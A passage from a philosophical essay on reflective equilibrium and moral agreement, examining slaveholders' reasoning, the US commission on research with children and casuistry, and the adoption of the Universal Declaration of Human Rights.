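Rawls's filter excludes the planter's judgement, because he would be ruined if it were false. But it accepts the same judgement from his cousin, a clergyman in Devon who holds it calmly and has no money in sugar. It also wrongly excludes a slave's judgement, because she has more to gain from abolition than anyone. T. R. Edward discusses this difficulty for people who suffer racial discrimination, and suggests that they start from similar cases in which they have less of a stake, such as a university that dismisses a man over a tattoo that does not affect his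 work. The principles that fit those cases will protect them too. This may well lead them to the right principles, but it still sets aside what they know about discrimination from experience.

The rule against hesitant judgements does more damage. Suppose the planter feels uneasy when a mother screams at a sale, and puts it down to weak nerves. Rawls would have him discard the one reaction most likely to correct him. Knight gives a more abstract example. One principle fits ten judgements that a person holds with little confidence, and its rival fits a single judgement of which he is certain. If he discards the ten first, the rival wins because the only judgement left is the one it fits. Knight would let hesitant judgements in and give them only the weight they deserve, and *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues for dropping the filter altogether. The planter's case suggests that at least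 the rule against hesitant judgements should go.

Knight excludes judgements that rest on factual error from considered judgements. If the planter approves of slavery because he wrongly believes that Africans cannot manage their own lives, his approval is not a considered judgement. But he doesn't know that his belief is false, so he will not exclude his own judgement.

A slaveholder can easily reach a narrow reflective equilibrium. The principle that people who can govern themselves may own people who cannot, provided the owners treat them decently, fits everything he believes. He may decide that decent treatment requires him to use the whip less.

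Wide equilibrium also requires him to consider the Golden Rule, so he asks how he would want others to treat him if he were a slave. He answers that someone who could not govern himself would want a kind master. In a 2015 address on slavery in the United States, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that real debates went much like this. Both sides accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God but disagreed about what followed from them.

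The planter's theory about Africans is weaker. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version of the method, required background theories to have some support apart from the judgements they are meant to back up. The planter's theory has no such support if his only evidence is that Africans are slaves and work badly for him. There was also evidence against it. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom from slavery, published his autobiography in London. A planter who read it and saw that Equiano reasoned at least as well as he did would have to doubt his theory. Without that theory, his principle gives him no right to own anyone.

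The planter could still look for another principle. The Old Testament contains laws about keeping slaves, and St Paul tells slaves to obey their masters. If the planter is surer of scripture than of anything he believes about fairness, he can weigh the two honestly and still keep his slaves without violating the method. Scripture was also a difficulty for his opponents. *The Problem of Moral Progress* describes how moderate American Protestants, including Francis Wayland, could not use the literal text of the Bible to argue that slavery was wrong in itself. They argued instead that it had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin.

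At least one real slaveholder reasoned his way to rejecting slavery. William Henry Brisbane of South Carolina edited a Baptist newspaper in the 1830s and used it to attack religious opponents of slavery. According to Furman University, he tried to refute Wayland and failed, and the more he studied the Bible, the less he could reconcile slavery with it. After two arrests and threats from a mob, he freed his slaves and fled to Ohio. His reasoning closely resembles the method Rawls recommends, and it changed his mind even though he had a great deal to lose.

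John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", joined the slave trade at twenty, stayed in it for almost ten years, and did not entirely break with it even after his conversion (Garaventa Center, 2019). The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as deeply religious and without scruples about the trade. Although he spent much of the more than thirty years after he left the sea examining his conscience, he came to look back on the trade with horror only late in life, when abolitionists had begun seriously to challenge it.

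### Whether the starting points deserve any trust

Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people feel sure of are more likely to be true. Hare thought these beliefs might be prejudice. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that they come from "discarded religious systems", from warped views of sex, or from customs that once helped a group to survive, and he later added evolution to the list. If these critics are right, a planter who was sure that slavery was right could have adjusted his moral judgements to fit one another and made his mistakes more consistent without correcting them.

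Singer's alternative was to ignore particular judgements and start again from self-evident axioms. This probably would not have helped the planter, who already accepted the Golden Rule. Sidgwick's axiom that another person's good matters as much as one's own would not have moved him either, since he thought Africans were better off as slaves. Kauppinen and Hirvelä argue that people who begin from abstract principles are more likely to reach abhorrent conclusions, because they have nothing to check the principles against. They also point out that a critic needs moral judgements of his own to show that something distorts other people's. For example, anyone who discounts the planter's opinion because he profits from slavery assumes that his profit has no bearing on whether slavery is just.

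Brandt's complaint is harder to answer, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept part of it. False beliefs can support one another as well as true ones can. Likewise, if ten independent witnesses are each right only half the time, their agreement doesn't make what they say any more likely to be true. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that considered judgements must have some credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. That seems correct, but it means that a person whose beliefs lack justification may be unable to discover this by making them more coherent.

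In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who starts from the considered judgement that people ought occasionally to kill at random, follows the method perfectly and still believes it at the end. Yuri Cath replied that a single mad judgement would not survive, because it would clash with everything else the person believed. It would survive only if the person also held many other bad judgements and probably some false background theories, and then the person might be terribly wrong without being unreasonable. This is reassuring about random killing, since nobody has such a set of beliefs. But the planter did have one about slavery, and his society had supplied the law, theology and false biology that supported it.

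Kauppinen and Hirvelä add that a person who has examined an awful belief as well as she can deserves more credit than one who has never examined it, even if neither is justified in holding it. A planter who read Equiano with an open mind might therefore deserve some credit that a planter who refused to read him would not.

Another objection is that different people reach different equilibria. If the planter and an abolitionist have both followed the method, each seems justified, and justification seems merely relative to the person. T. M. Scanlon denies this. Someone can grant that the planter searched conscientiously for an equilibrium without granting that he is justified in what he found. Scanlon would look for the point where the two men's reasoning diverged and ask which of them made the better choice there. Often this question could be answered. The planter, for example, had never listened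 to anyone he owned, while the abolitionist had perhaps read several enslaved authors. If no mistake comes to light, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified, which is much harder to believe about slavery than about tax rates.

By now the defenders have told people to consider evolution, economics, scripture, slaves' autobiographies and where their opponents went wrong. Singer called such a method "close to vacuous", and Joseph Raz said that it only sends philosophers back to their usual arguments. Scanlon answered that the charge was largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The method does not let anyone treat a class of judgements or principles as justified in advance on some other basis, or leave out any class of considered judgements. It therefore rules out Singer's axioms and a planter's refusal to let anything count against scripture. So the method has some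 content, but its conclusions depend almost entirely on the arguments and evidence people bring to it.

### Doing without principles

The planter and the modern reader both looked for a principle. A particularist like Dancy would object to requiring one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the requirement may be arbitrary, since reflective equilibrium lets people revise everything else. Rawls supplied an alternative, apparently by accident. The index to his later book *Political Liberalism* defines reflective equilibrium as the state in which "judgments at all levels of generality are in line on due reflection", without mentioning principles. François Schroeter describes a similar practice, in which people make their vague moral ideas precise, as Socrates' companions did, and give some of them up when they conflict, without intending to build a theory.

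This version would suit someone who trusts clear cases and has no theory of the good. It would have been enough for the modern reader, who could have compared a leased convict directly with a slave and seen that their situations were too alike for her to approve of one and condemn the other.

It is less effective against the planter. "It is wrong to enslave this Englishman" and "it is right to enslave this African" do not contradict each other unless he also accepts something more general, such as that a man's ancestry is no reason to own him. The version without principles allows general judgements of this kind, so a person can use it to catch such inconsistencies without anything like a complete theory. But a strict particularist, who distrusts even modest generalisations, can only ask the planter to see that the two men are alike, and the planter will think they are different.

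### What changed British minds

Anderson doubts that reflection of any kind was the main reason people came to see slavery as wrong. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes philosophers' intuitions about imaginary cases as simulated deliberation. People often regret real decisions they deliberated about carefully, so she thinks they should trust deliberation about imaginary ones even less.

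Anderson's example is the French philosopher Condorcet, an opponent of slavery. He held that women should have equal rights immediately, because denying them those rights was a violation. He also held that slavery violated the rights of slaves, but he wanted to free them over several decades so that their owners would not be ruined. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. A defender of reflective equilibrium could rightly say that the method is meant to expose this kind of mismatch, but Condorcet did not see his own, even though he was one of the cleverest men in Europe.

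In Anderson's view, people with power arrange the rules to suit themselves and then assume that everyone accepts them. They change their minds when those below them make it difficult to go on as usual. She calls such challenges *contention*, which includes petitions, boycotts, strikes and disobedience as well as argument. Slaves who walked off a plantation, broke tools, or killed and roasted the owner's pig were showing that they did not accept the system. American slaveholders filled volumes with the claim that slaves were happier than wage labourers in the North. Slaves' behaviour was evidence against this claim, since they kept escaping to the North, and northern workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves.

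The British campaign fits much of this. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes the pamphlets, poems and sermons that spread across the country within a few years, the petitions that local societies sent to Parliament, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that people of different classes and religions joined. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but it revived because activists persisted at home and slaves resisted in the colonies. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. Tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica revolted at Christmas 1831, and Parliament abolished slavery in 1833.

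Anderson thinks people also learn by living under new rules, in what she calls experiments in living. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) discusses how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried free labour after emancipation, and how the freed people fought over its terms. Whether such an experiment counts as a success depends on who interprets it. Jamaican planters saw sugar production fall and called emancipation a failure, while many of the people they had owned were farming plots of their own. Anderson therefore wants everyone affected to help design and interpret the experiment.

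Some abolitionists had already lost patience with argument. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked whether he must prove that a slave is a man, and said that the time called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument". Yaure's *Deliberation and Emancipation* draws on Douglass and Martin Delany to argue that being reasonable with the defenders of an oppressive ideology can help sustain it.

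However, the history does not show that contention did more than reflection. The people who gave up sugar were mostly not slaves and gained nothing by it, so the pamphlets must have persuaded many of them. In Asterisk's *making sense of moral change*, Brown says the campaign began in the late 1780s because the American Revolution and its aftermath had created a new political and moral climate. The evidence also comes from only one country, Britain. Infants cannot organise, yet many countries protect them by law because adults thought about what they owed them.

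Anderson says that when hundreds of thousands of people organise to reject a system, this is very strong evidence that not everybody can accept it. But hundreds of thousands of men also fought for the Confederacy, whose leaders rejected abolition, so the same reasoning seems to count against abolition. She can reply that slaves' protests correct the bias of the powerful, while slaveholders' protests express it. That is a good reply, but it is a moral judgement about whose complaint deserves weight, and she would have to defend it by the kind of reflection she distrusts. Her claim for contention is modest, since she compares it to the double-blind trials that protect medical researchers from wishful thinking, which make a result more reliable without guaranteeing it.

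Knight's version of reflective equilibrium could accommodate much of this. He thinks that people must take other people's judgements seriously and seek out experiences that offset their upbringing. For example, a white middle-class man might learn something from a film about the lives of black working-class women. The planter had hardly begun to do either, and Anderson explains why he was unlikely to start unless somebody made him.

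### Whose agreement had been counted

Around 1789, roughly nine in ten people in Jamaica were slaves. Even if every free person there had approved of slavery, only a tenth of the population would have been in agreement, so the planters' conviction was never close to being a clear case. Even Aristotle, writing for free men, mentioned opponents who said that slavery was unjust because it rested only on force.

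Asking everyone, including slaves, would not necessarily have produced agreement that slavery was wrong. A slave who runs away shows that he rejects his own enslavement, but he may not object to other people's. In Rome, freed slaves often bought slaves themselves. In most slave societies, asking everyone would probably have shown that slavery was a hard case, which free people had mistaken for a clear one because they asked only each other.

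Some philosophers have tried to include more people's views in reflective equilibrium. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, sorts the proposals by who supplies the principles and the judgements. For Daniels, a single philosopher supplies both. For a book on disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed members of the public, including disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response to the interviewees' beliefs and explanations. David Miller takes principles from the public and judgements from the philosopher. In his later work, Rawls looks for an overlapping consensus among people with different doctrines.

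Baderin would take judgements about cases only from the public. She argues that philosophers' own judgements are already influenced by the theories they favour, so they are a poor test of those theories. She still allows philosophers to reject what the public thinks. Her argument is persuasive about philosophers, but a survey of respectable opinion in Jamaica would have replaced their bias towards theories with a bias towards protecting the sugar trade. Wolff and de-Shalit's approach would have done better, because they interviewed the people who were worst off. Daniels warns against starting with only widely shared judgements, which in 1780 would have excluded those of the abolitionists.

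### Bad facts or bad morals

If slaveholders were wrong only about the facts, their error does little to discredit moral agreement. They believed that Africans could not reason or look after themselves and were content in slavery. Aristotle believed that some people could not deliberate. On this argument, correcting these beliefs leaves principles that most people still hold, such as that adults who can run their own lives should be free to do so.

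This is partly right, as Equiano's effect on the planter's theory suggests. But suppose Aristotle had been right that some adults could not deliberate. Some adults with severe intellectual disabilities cannot, and hardly anyone now thinks that they may therefore be bought, worked for profit and sold. People think their disability entitles them to care. Aristotle's conclusion would have been wrong even if his facts had been right, so part of his error was moral.

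People were also partly to blame for their factual errors. Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* treats the abolitionists and later social movements as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action. In earlier work, she argued that people who lived by slavery often chose not to know what was wrong with it. Their laws support her argument. In 1740 South Carolina made it a crime to teach a slave to write, which would have been unnecessary if slaves could not learn.

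## The US commission on research with human subjects: agreement case by case

In 1972 newspapers revealed that government doctors in Alabama had left about 400 black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress responded to this and other scandals in 1974 by setting up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, a much more mixed group than the Jamaican planters. The Commission had to recommend when researchers may experiment on people, particularly children, prisoners and patients in mental institutions, and to identify the basic ethical principles of such research.

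Stephen Toulmin (1982), a British philosopher who worked for the Commission as a consultant, describes it in *Equity and Principles*. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. One observer joked that the country would now see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote". Brock (1995), in *Public Moral Discourse*, explains why that sounds absurd. A majority can reasonably decide whether to build a park, but counting votes cannot show whether a dying patient has a right to refuse treatment.

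By Toulmin's account, the commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, even details, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. They never divided into scientists and non-scientists, and when they did disagree, they knew exactly what they disagreed about. They became confused only afterwards, when they asked themselves which principles justified their conclusions, and the Catholics and humanists each appealed to their own. They had reached what philosophers now call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same result without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it.

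### From a blood test to an epidemic

Informed consent is the usual justification for experimenting on adults, but young children cannot give it. If nobody did research on children, though, doctors would have to treat them by guesswork. Hospitals once routinely gave premature babies extra oxygen, which blinded thousands of them before researchers discovered the cause.

In the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977), the commissioners divided such research into four groups:

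- Some research carries no more than *minimal risk*, the risk that healthy children meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. Taking a blood sample is an example. The commissioners found this fairly easy to accept.
- Some carries more risk but may help the child who takes part, like a new drug for a child whom every existing treatment has failed. They accepted this if the likely benefit justified the risk and the child had no better alternative.
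- Some carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no benefit. They accepted this only if the extra risk was minor, the procedure resembled what children with the same illness already go through, and the knowledge was vital for understanding or treating that illness.
- Some fits none of these groups but might prevent a disaster, such as testing a vaccine during an epidemic. They left the decision to a national ethics board and a cabinet secretary, after public comment.

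In each group, researchers would normally need the parents' permission and the agreement of any child aged seven or over.

Suppose a boy with leukaemia has already had several spinal taps, and researchers ask for one more, which will not help him but may help later patients. He belongs in the third group if the extra risk is minor. Nine commissioners were willing to allow this kind of research. They pointed out that parents let their children ski and play contact sports, which are also risky and of doubtful benefit. Two commissioners dissented, but the vote was unanimous on everything else.

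One dissenter, the paediatrician Robert Cooke, objected that the parents were volunteering, not the child. He also complained that nobody had defined a "minor" increase in risk, and predicted that the hospital committees reviewing research would interpret the term very differently. A survey that Seema Shah and colleagues published in 2004 confirmed his prediction. Of the 188 committee chairs surveyed, 23 per cent rated an allergy skin test as minimal risk, 43 per cent as a minor increase, and 27 per cent as more than a minor increase.

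The other dissenter, a lawyer called Robert Turtle, thought the rule unfair to sick children. If the skiing example justifies letting parents expose a child to some extra risk, it does so for healthy children too, yet the Commission allowed the extra risk only for sick ones. Turtle thought children who already suffer more than others deserve more protection. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, replied that researchers can study these diseases only in children who have them. This answers the charge that researchers would pick sick children for convenience, but it doesn't explain why the boy with leukaemia should put up with another needle for somebody else's sake.

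The commissioners split over the third group but not over the fourth, even though the fourth could involve much greater risks. They could agree on the fourth because they settled only who should decide. They chose not to decide in advance of a real emergency whether an epidemic could justify endangering children. Turtle had feared that officials would impose a "kiddie draft" in the next health scare, and he accepted the recommendation because it gave Congress notice and time to act. He wrote that his colleagues had accommodated him on every point except the rule about sick children.

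So the commissioners reached some of their agreement by bargaining. Because the eleven of them negotiated the text, they did not judge it independently, and their unanimity is weaker evidence that the text is morally correct than it first appears. But the text can still guide action well. The government proposed regulations based on the recommendations in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), and the final rules of 1983 kept the four groups.

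### Casuistry and its revival

Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, a commissioner who had been a Jesuit priest, came to think that the Commission had rediscovered an old method called casuistry. Gaffney's review of their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, published under the same title, traces their interest in the method to their work on research with human subjects. A casuist judges a new case by comparing it with clear ones rather than deriving a verdict from a general principle. Catholic theologians practised casuistry most actively between about 1550 and 1650, largely to help priests advise people who came to confession.

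The casuist starts from a clear case, the paradigm. He then orders other cases by how far they depart from it, changing one circumstance at a time, such as who acts, what they do, why and to whom. He can be almost certain of his verdict in cases close to the paradigm, but it becomes only probable in cases further away, and eventually sensible people disagree.

Jonsen and Toulmin used the history of usury as an example. It was clearly wrong for a rich man to charge a starving neighbour for a loan. A merchant who lends money he would otherwise have used in his business is different, because he gives up a profit. Someone who puts money into a trading voyage, and loses it if the ship sinks, is even less like the rich man. Casuists gradually allowed the merchant and the investor to receive more than they had paid out, while still condemning the rich man.

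In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras gives a modern series of cases. It begins with the Nazi doctors who froze prisoners to learn about hypothermia, often killing them. It ends with the medical director of a nursing home who wants to film patients with Alzheimer's disease at meals to find out why some refuse to eat. These patients cannot give informed consent either. But the director is studying a problem that patients like them suffer from, filming them is not dangerous, their families have agreed, and an ethics committee is supervising. A casuist may conclude that the study is acceptable, though he should be less sure of this than he is that the Nazi experiments were wrong. He doesn't need to decide in advance how much weight consent should always have against medical knowledge.

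### Surer of the verdict than of the principle

Toulmin thought the commissioners were more certain of the verdicts they shared than of the principles they gave to justify them, for instance when they considered consent procedures for research on five-year-olds. He concluded that the principles did not support the verdicts. In his view, a Catholic commissioner who cites Catholic principles is connecting his moral judgement to his other beliefs, and tells us more about Catholicism than about ethics.

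If Toulmin was right about the commissioners' confidence, they must have had some other ground for their verdicts. Someone whose only reason for judging a trial wrong is that a principle forbids it should begin to doubt the verdict when they begin to doubt the principle. But this would not show that the other ground was a good one, since planters were also very sure of their verdicts. Nor would it show that the commissioners judged without principles, since people can follow rules they can't state well. Most people, for example, can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical but give a poor account of the rule it breaks.

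The published record also fits Toulmin's account rather badly. In the National Commission's report on children, the majority gave its reasons in two statements. Neither is distinctively Catholic or humanist, and both appeal to the same three principles: beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), respect for persons, and justice. A professor of Christian ethics and a professor of behavioural biology signed the same statement, and two commissioners signed both.

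The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects restated these three principles in its 1978 *Belmont Report*. It connected respect for persons with informed consent, beneficence with weighing risks against benefits, and justice with the fair selection of subjects. First Things' *A Matter of Principles?* therefore treats the Commission as an early and influential user of the method Toulmin opposed, which works down from principles to cases.

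The order of events gives Toulmin some support. Galt's *An Interview with Tom Beauchamp, Early Bioethics Innovator* reports that the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who joined the Commission in 1975, wrote most of the *Belmont Report*. The commissioners had made most of their detailed recommendations before the report appeared. However, they were using the three principles by 1977, so they did not invent them at the end to organize their recommendations.

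Toulmin could reply that "justice" is so broad a word that almost anyone can endorse it, which hides disagreement. The dispute about sick children gives this reply some support. Turtle accused the majority of violating its own principle of justice, while the majority thought it had complied. In this dispute the commissioners, like Euthyphro and his relatives, shared their principles but disagreed about the verdict, which is the reverse of what Toulmin described. Comparing cases did not settle the dispute either.

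*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether people who share verdicts also share reasons. In the study, people and AI language models judged 500 short moral scenarios and, for some of them, chose reasons from a list based on Ross's duties. People agreed with one another on 88 per cent of verdicts, but in everyday cases their reasons overlapped by only 0.42 with one another's and 0.35 with the models', on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports Toulmin, though the study included only five people, all from Central Europe. Also, two people who tick different reasons for condemning a lie might each accept the other's reason.

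### Whether choosing a clear case needs a principle

Beauchamp and James Childress wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which became the standard textbook in the field. Its four main principles are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Like Ross's duties, each can give way to another in a particular case. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp defends them against the casuists with an example. Suppose one man will die without another man's bone marrow. However many facts we know about the two men, we can conclude that the second ought to donate only if we also accept a moral premise, such as that people ought to save others in this way when they can.

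Brock argues similarly that anyone who gives a reason for a verdict has already gone beyond the single case. If a doctor defends ending a patient's life by saying that the patient asked her to, she has mentioned something that could be true of other patients. A particularist like Dancy would answer that such a request need not count the same way in every case.

Arras objects that casuists need principles even to choose which clear case to start from. The nursing-home study, which involved confused old people in an institution, looks harmless compared with the Nazi experiments. It looks more worrying when the starting point is a 1963 case in which doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients without telling them what the injections contained. To decide which comparison matters more, casuists need some idea of which similarities are morally important.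 Arras ridicules the alternative, that people simply see how a case should be classified, as "immaculate perception".

The dispute about sick children illustrates his point. The majority compared the boy with leukaemia to a child whose parents take him skiing. Turtle compared him to someone who already bears more than his fair share of burdens and is asked to bear more. Both comparisons are sensible, and the cases alone do not show which is better.

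This is a serious problem for casuists who want no principles. But it doesn't show that principles come first, because applying a principle also takes judgement. Somebody has to recognise that an extra spinal tap is the kind of burden a principle of justice covers. If recognising this always required a further principle, nobody could ever apply one. Arras accepts that principles and cases should correct each other, as in reflective equilibrium, and thinks moderate casuists can accept this too. Beauchamp uses the same method and regards casuistry as compatible with his principles.

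Beauchamp still worries that casuists have no good way to keep out prejudice. If they misjudge the first case, they may repeat the mistake in every case they compare with it. Even if they judge it correctly, they can still reach a bad conclusion through a series of small steps. Some early modern casuists began with killing in self-defence, went on to killing in defence of property, and ended by allowing a gentleman to kill a man who was about to slap him. Blaise Pascal mocked them in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), and "casuistry" became a word for clever excuses. Stable principles might have stopped them sooner, although the planters also had stable principles and interpreted them to suit themselves.

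Shared verdicts may also come from a shared culture. Arras points out that the same principle means different things in different places. In the United States, doctors had come to think that patients should know their diagnosis. In a Japanese cancer ward, a woman wanted to know hers and to talk about it with other patients. This baffled the staff, who sent her on long walks in the hospital gardens.

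Toulmin's own history of Roman law suggests the same worry. The priests who judged disputes in early Rome cited no rules and gave no reasons. They could do this because Rome was a small town whose people trusted them and had much the same ideas of fairness. When the city grew and began to rule foreigners, its judges needed rules.

The commissioners may have agreed for similar reasons. They differed in religion and profession, but all were successful Americans, and ten of the eleven had a doctorate or a law degree. They consulted other people much more than the planters did, by holding public hearings and organising a conference to hear from minorities. But the commission included none of the children whom researchers might use as subjects.

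### Two accounts of common morality

Beauchamp takes his principles from what he calls the common morality, which "all reasonable persons share and acknowledge". He thinks people agree far more about its general rules than philosophers agree about their theories. This is plausible, but if rejecting a rule is enough to make someone unreasonable, the agreement is only verbal, like the agreement that murder is wrong when "murder" means wrongful killing.

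The American philosopher Bernard Gert gave a more detailed account of common morality. Its ten rules prohibit killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving people of freedom, depriving them of pleasure, deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty, by which Gert chiefly meant the duties of their job. To justify breaking a rule, a person must ask whether an impartial and rational person could want everybody to know that they may break it in the same circumstances. Gert's common morality is not a complete theory of the good, and he did not expect this test to settle everything. Rational people may rank harms differently, make different predictions, or disagree about whether the rules protect animals and fetuses.

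Gert and K. Danner Clouser complained in 1990 that Beauchamp and Childress's principles are little more than chapter headings, because telling a doctor to consider justice gives her something to think about but does not tell her what to do. Beauchamp replies that people must make principles more specific as they use them. For example, a doctor who is also a researcher owes care to her present patients and knowledge to future ones. One solution is a rule that she may treat and study the same patient only if she tells him about the conflict. Beauchamp admits that people partly decide on such rules rather than discover them, so general agreement on the principle does not automatically extend to the rule.

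The two accounts also differ about helping others. Beauchamp and Childress count doing good as an obligation, at least in some circumstances. Gert thought morality requires people not to harm strangers, but only encourages them to help. If the boy with leukaemia has some obligation to help other sick children, his parents may be meeting it for him when they agree to the extra spinal tap. But if helping is admirable and optional, they are volunteering him for a procedure he has no obligation to undergo. Two careful descriptions of what everyone supposedly accepts therefore lead to different answers to the question that split the Commission.

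### Doing without moral theory

The philosopher Annette Baier, who took much of her approach from Hume, thought the search for a theory was a mistake. In *Postures of the Mind* (1985) she complained that courses in medical and business ethics teach students that rival theories lead to different conclusions, and that students end up believing none of the theories, much as a course in comparative religion may leave them without a faith. Arras finds the same problem in hospitals, where telling a nurse that a Kantian would do one thing and a utilitarian another is little help. He adds that even people who shared a theory could disagree about euthanasia, because they might value biological life differently or expect different consequences from a change in the law. Baier wanted people to start instead from practices they already live by, such as trusting one another, and to reform them where they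 find faults on reflection.

Bernard Williams attacked moral theory more broadly in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He saw no reason to expect that everything people care about morally would reduce to one or two basic considerations. He thought modern people had too few ethical ideas, whereas theorists tend to suspect that people have too many, some of them mere prejudices. Words like "cruel" and "treacherous" describe an act as well as condemning it, and we lose something if we replace them all with "wrong". In an earlier essay, he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger and saves his wife. Williams wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he first has to satisfy himself that morality permits this.

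Critics reply that people without a theory have no way to challenge a bad custom that everyone around them accepts. Williams thought they could still ask what justifies the custom, and whether the people who benefit from it are deceiving themselves or others. Asking this would have been enough to expose the planters' claims about Africans. He also did not object to using principles. From 1977 to 1979 he chaired a British committee on obscenity and film censorship, which held that the law should suppress only what could be shown to harm people.

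But Williams's view gives little support to the idea that agreement reveals moral truths. He thought that if scientists came to agree, the best explanation might be that the world is as they say it is, but he expected agreement in ethics to have a different explanation, perhaps that people needed a way to live together. On his view, the commissioners could have made good rules for research on children without discovering any moral truths that held before they met.

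## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights: agreement without an agreed reason

The governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 had much less in common than the eleven American commissioners did before they began. Their delegates included communists, Catholics, Muslims and liberals, who had no shared account of what a right is or where rights come from. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain thought such people could still draw up a single list of rights. Lorenzini (2018), in *Jacques Maritain on Anti-Semitism and Human Rights*, quotes his summary: "We agree about the rights, providing we aren't asked why".

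### UNESCO's survey

Maritain was commenting on a survey by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, wanted to develop a "world philosophy" and saw an opportunity when the UN set up a Commission on Human Rights under Eleanor Roosevelt. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes the survey in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April 1947, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to thinkers, politicians and institutions, and received about sixty replies. A committee of scholars met in Paris in June to study the replies and sent its conclusions to the Commission in August.

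According to Lorenzini, the replies listed largely similar rights but justified them in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Maritain had predicted this in his own reply. Maritain believed that human rights come from natural law, and ultimately from God, and that people who justified them differently were mistaken. An interview in Di Donato and Grimi's *Metaphysics of Human Rights* (2019) quotes his view that justifications are indispensable, because people want to accept only what is true, but "powerless to create agreement".

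Some later scholars took the survey as proof that every culture already accepts human rights. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him so in 2005. Goodale traced the claim to Mary Ann Glendon's 2001 book, and then to a volume of thirty replies that UNESCO published in 1949 with an introduction by Maritain. In the archives he found twenty-two more replies and some refusals. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, had declined because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. The volume also left out the anthropologist Melville Herskovits's reply, which became the basis of a sceptical statement by the American Anthropological Association.

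The survey was a poor sample of world opinion. *Letters to the Contrary* notes that Huxley had to ask two Indian writers, Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar, to reply so that the inquiry would reach beyond Europe. UNESCO had also sent everyone a list of rights to consider, which may be one reason the replies contained similar lists.

The survey also did little to shape the Declaration. According to The UNESCO Courier, most members of the Commission apparently didn't know about the survey when they considered UNESCO's report in December 1947, and some were angry. They voted 8 to 4 not to circulate the report or use it in drafting. Their surprise is a little odd, because UNESCO told the Commission that it had announced its plans at the first session and had been in continuous contact with the UN's human rights staff. What the governments did is a better place to look for evidence of Maritain's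 claim.

### The vote of December 1948

The United Nations' *Social, Humanitarian and Cultural Questions* records that a General Assembly committee spent 81 meetings on the draft and received 168 proposals containing amendments. On 10 December the Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained, and the UN General Assembly's *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists two more, Honduras and Yemen, as not voting.

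South Africa abstained because it thought the Declaration went beyond the rights that everyone recognises. Its delegate said that telling a person he could not live in a particular area did not injure his dignity, and that holding otherwise would destroy the country's "multi-racial structure". Saudi Arabia's delegate objected that the text relied largely on Western patterns of culture. The Saudi government also objected to the right to change one's religion, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works.

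The other six abstainers were the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. They complained that the text did not condemn fascism, protect national minorities or guarantee that workers could use their rights. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *183rd plenary meeting* (1948), Yugoslavia's delegate said that the text treated man as an isolated individual.

The delegates also voted on each article separately. They were unanimous on the articles about life, slavery and torture, and on the seven that follow them. Six countries opposed freedom of movement, and seven opposed freedom of expression. Nine abstained on Article 1, which comes closest to giving a reason for the rights by describing human beings as equal in dignity and endowed with reason and conscience. This fits Maritain's observation that disagreement begins when people ask why, though countries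 also abstained on articles that gave no reasons.

Some of the unanimity required little commitment. Nobody opposed the article calling for "periodic and genuine elections" by universal suffrage, though the Soviet Union allowed only one party and South Africa denied the vote to most of its people. Roosevelt, speaking for the United States, had assured the delegates that the Declaration imposed no legal obligations.

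Many people had no say in the Declaration. Only four African countries were members of the UN, and one was South Africa. The draft contained a separate article applying the rights to people in colonies, but Britain proposed replacing it with a paragraph in Article 2 and won the vote 29 to 17, with 10 abstentions. Still, the Declaration was not simply a Western text. openDemocracy's *How human rights went global* credits delegates from India, the Dominican Republic and Denmark with changing "all men" to "all human beings", and an Egyptian with the phrase that extends the rights to territories under a member state's jurisdiction. In 1993, when most of the colonies had become independent, 171 states reaffirmed the Declaration at a conference in Vienna, which is better evidence of wide agreement, at least among governments, than the 1948 vote.

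### Agreeing on results and agreeing on rules

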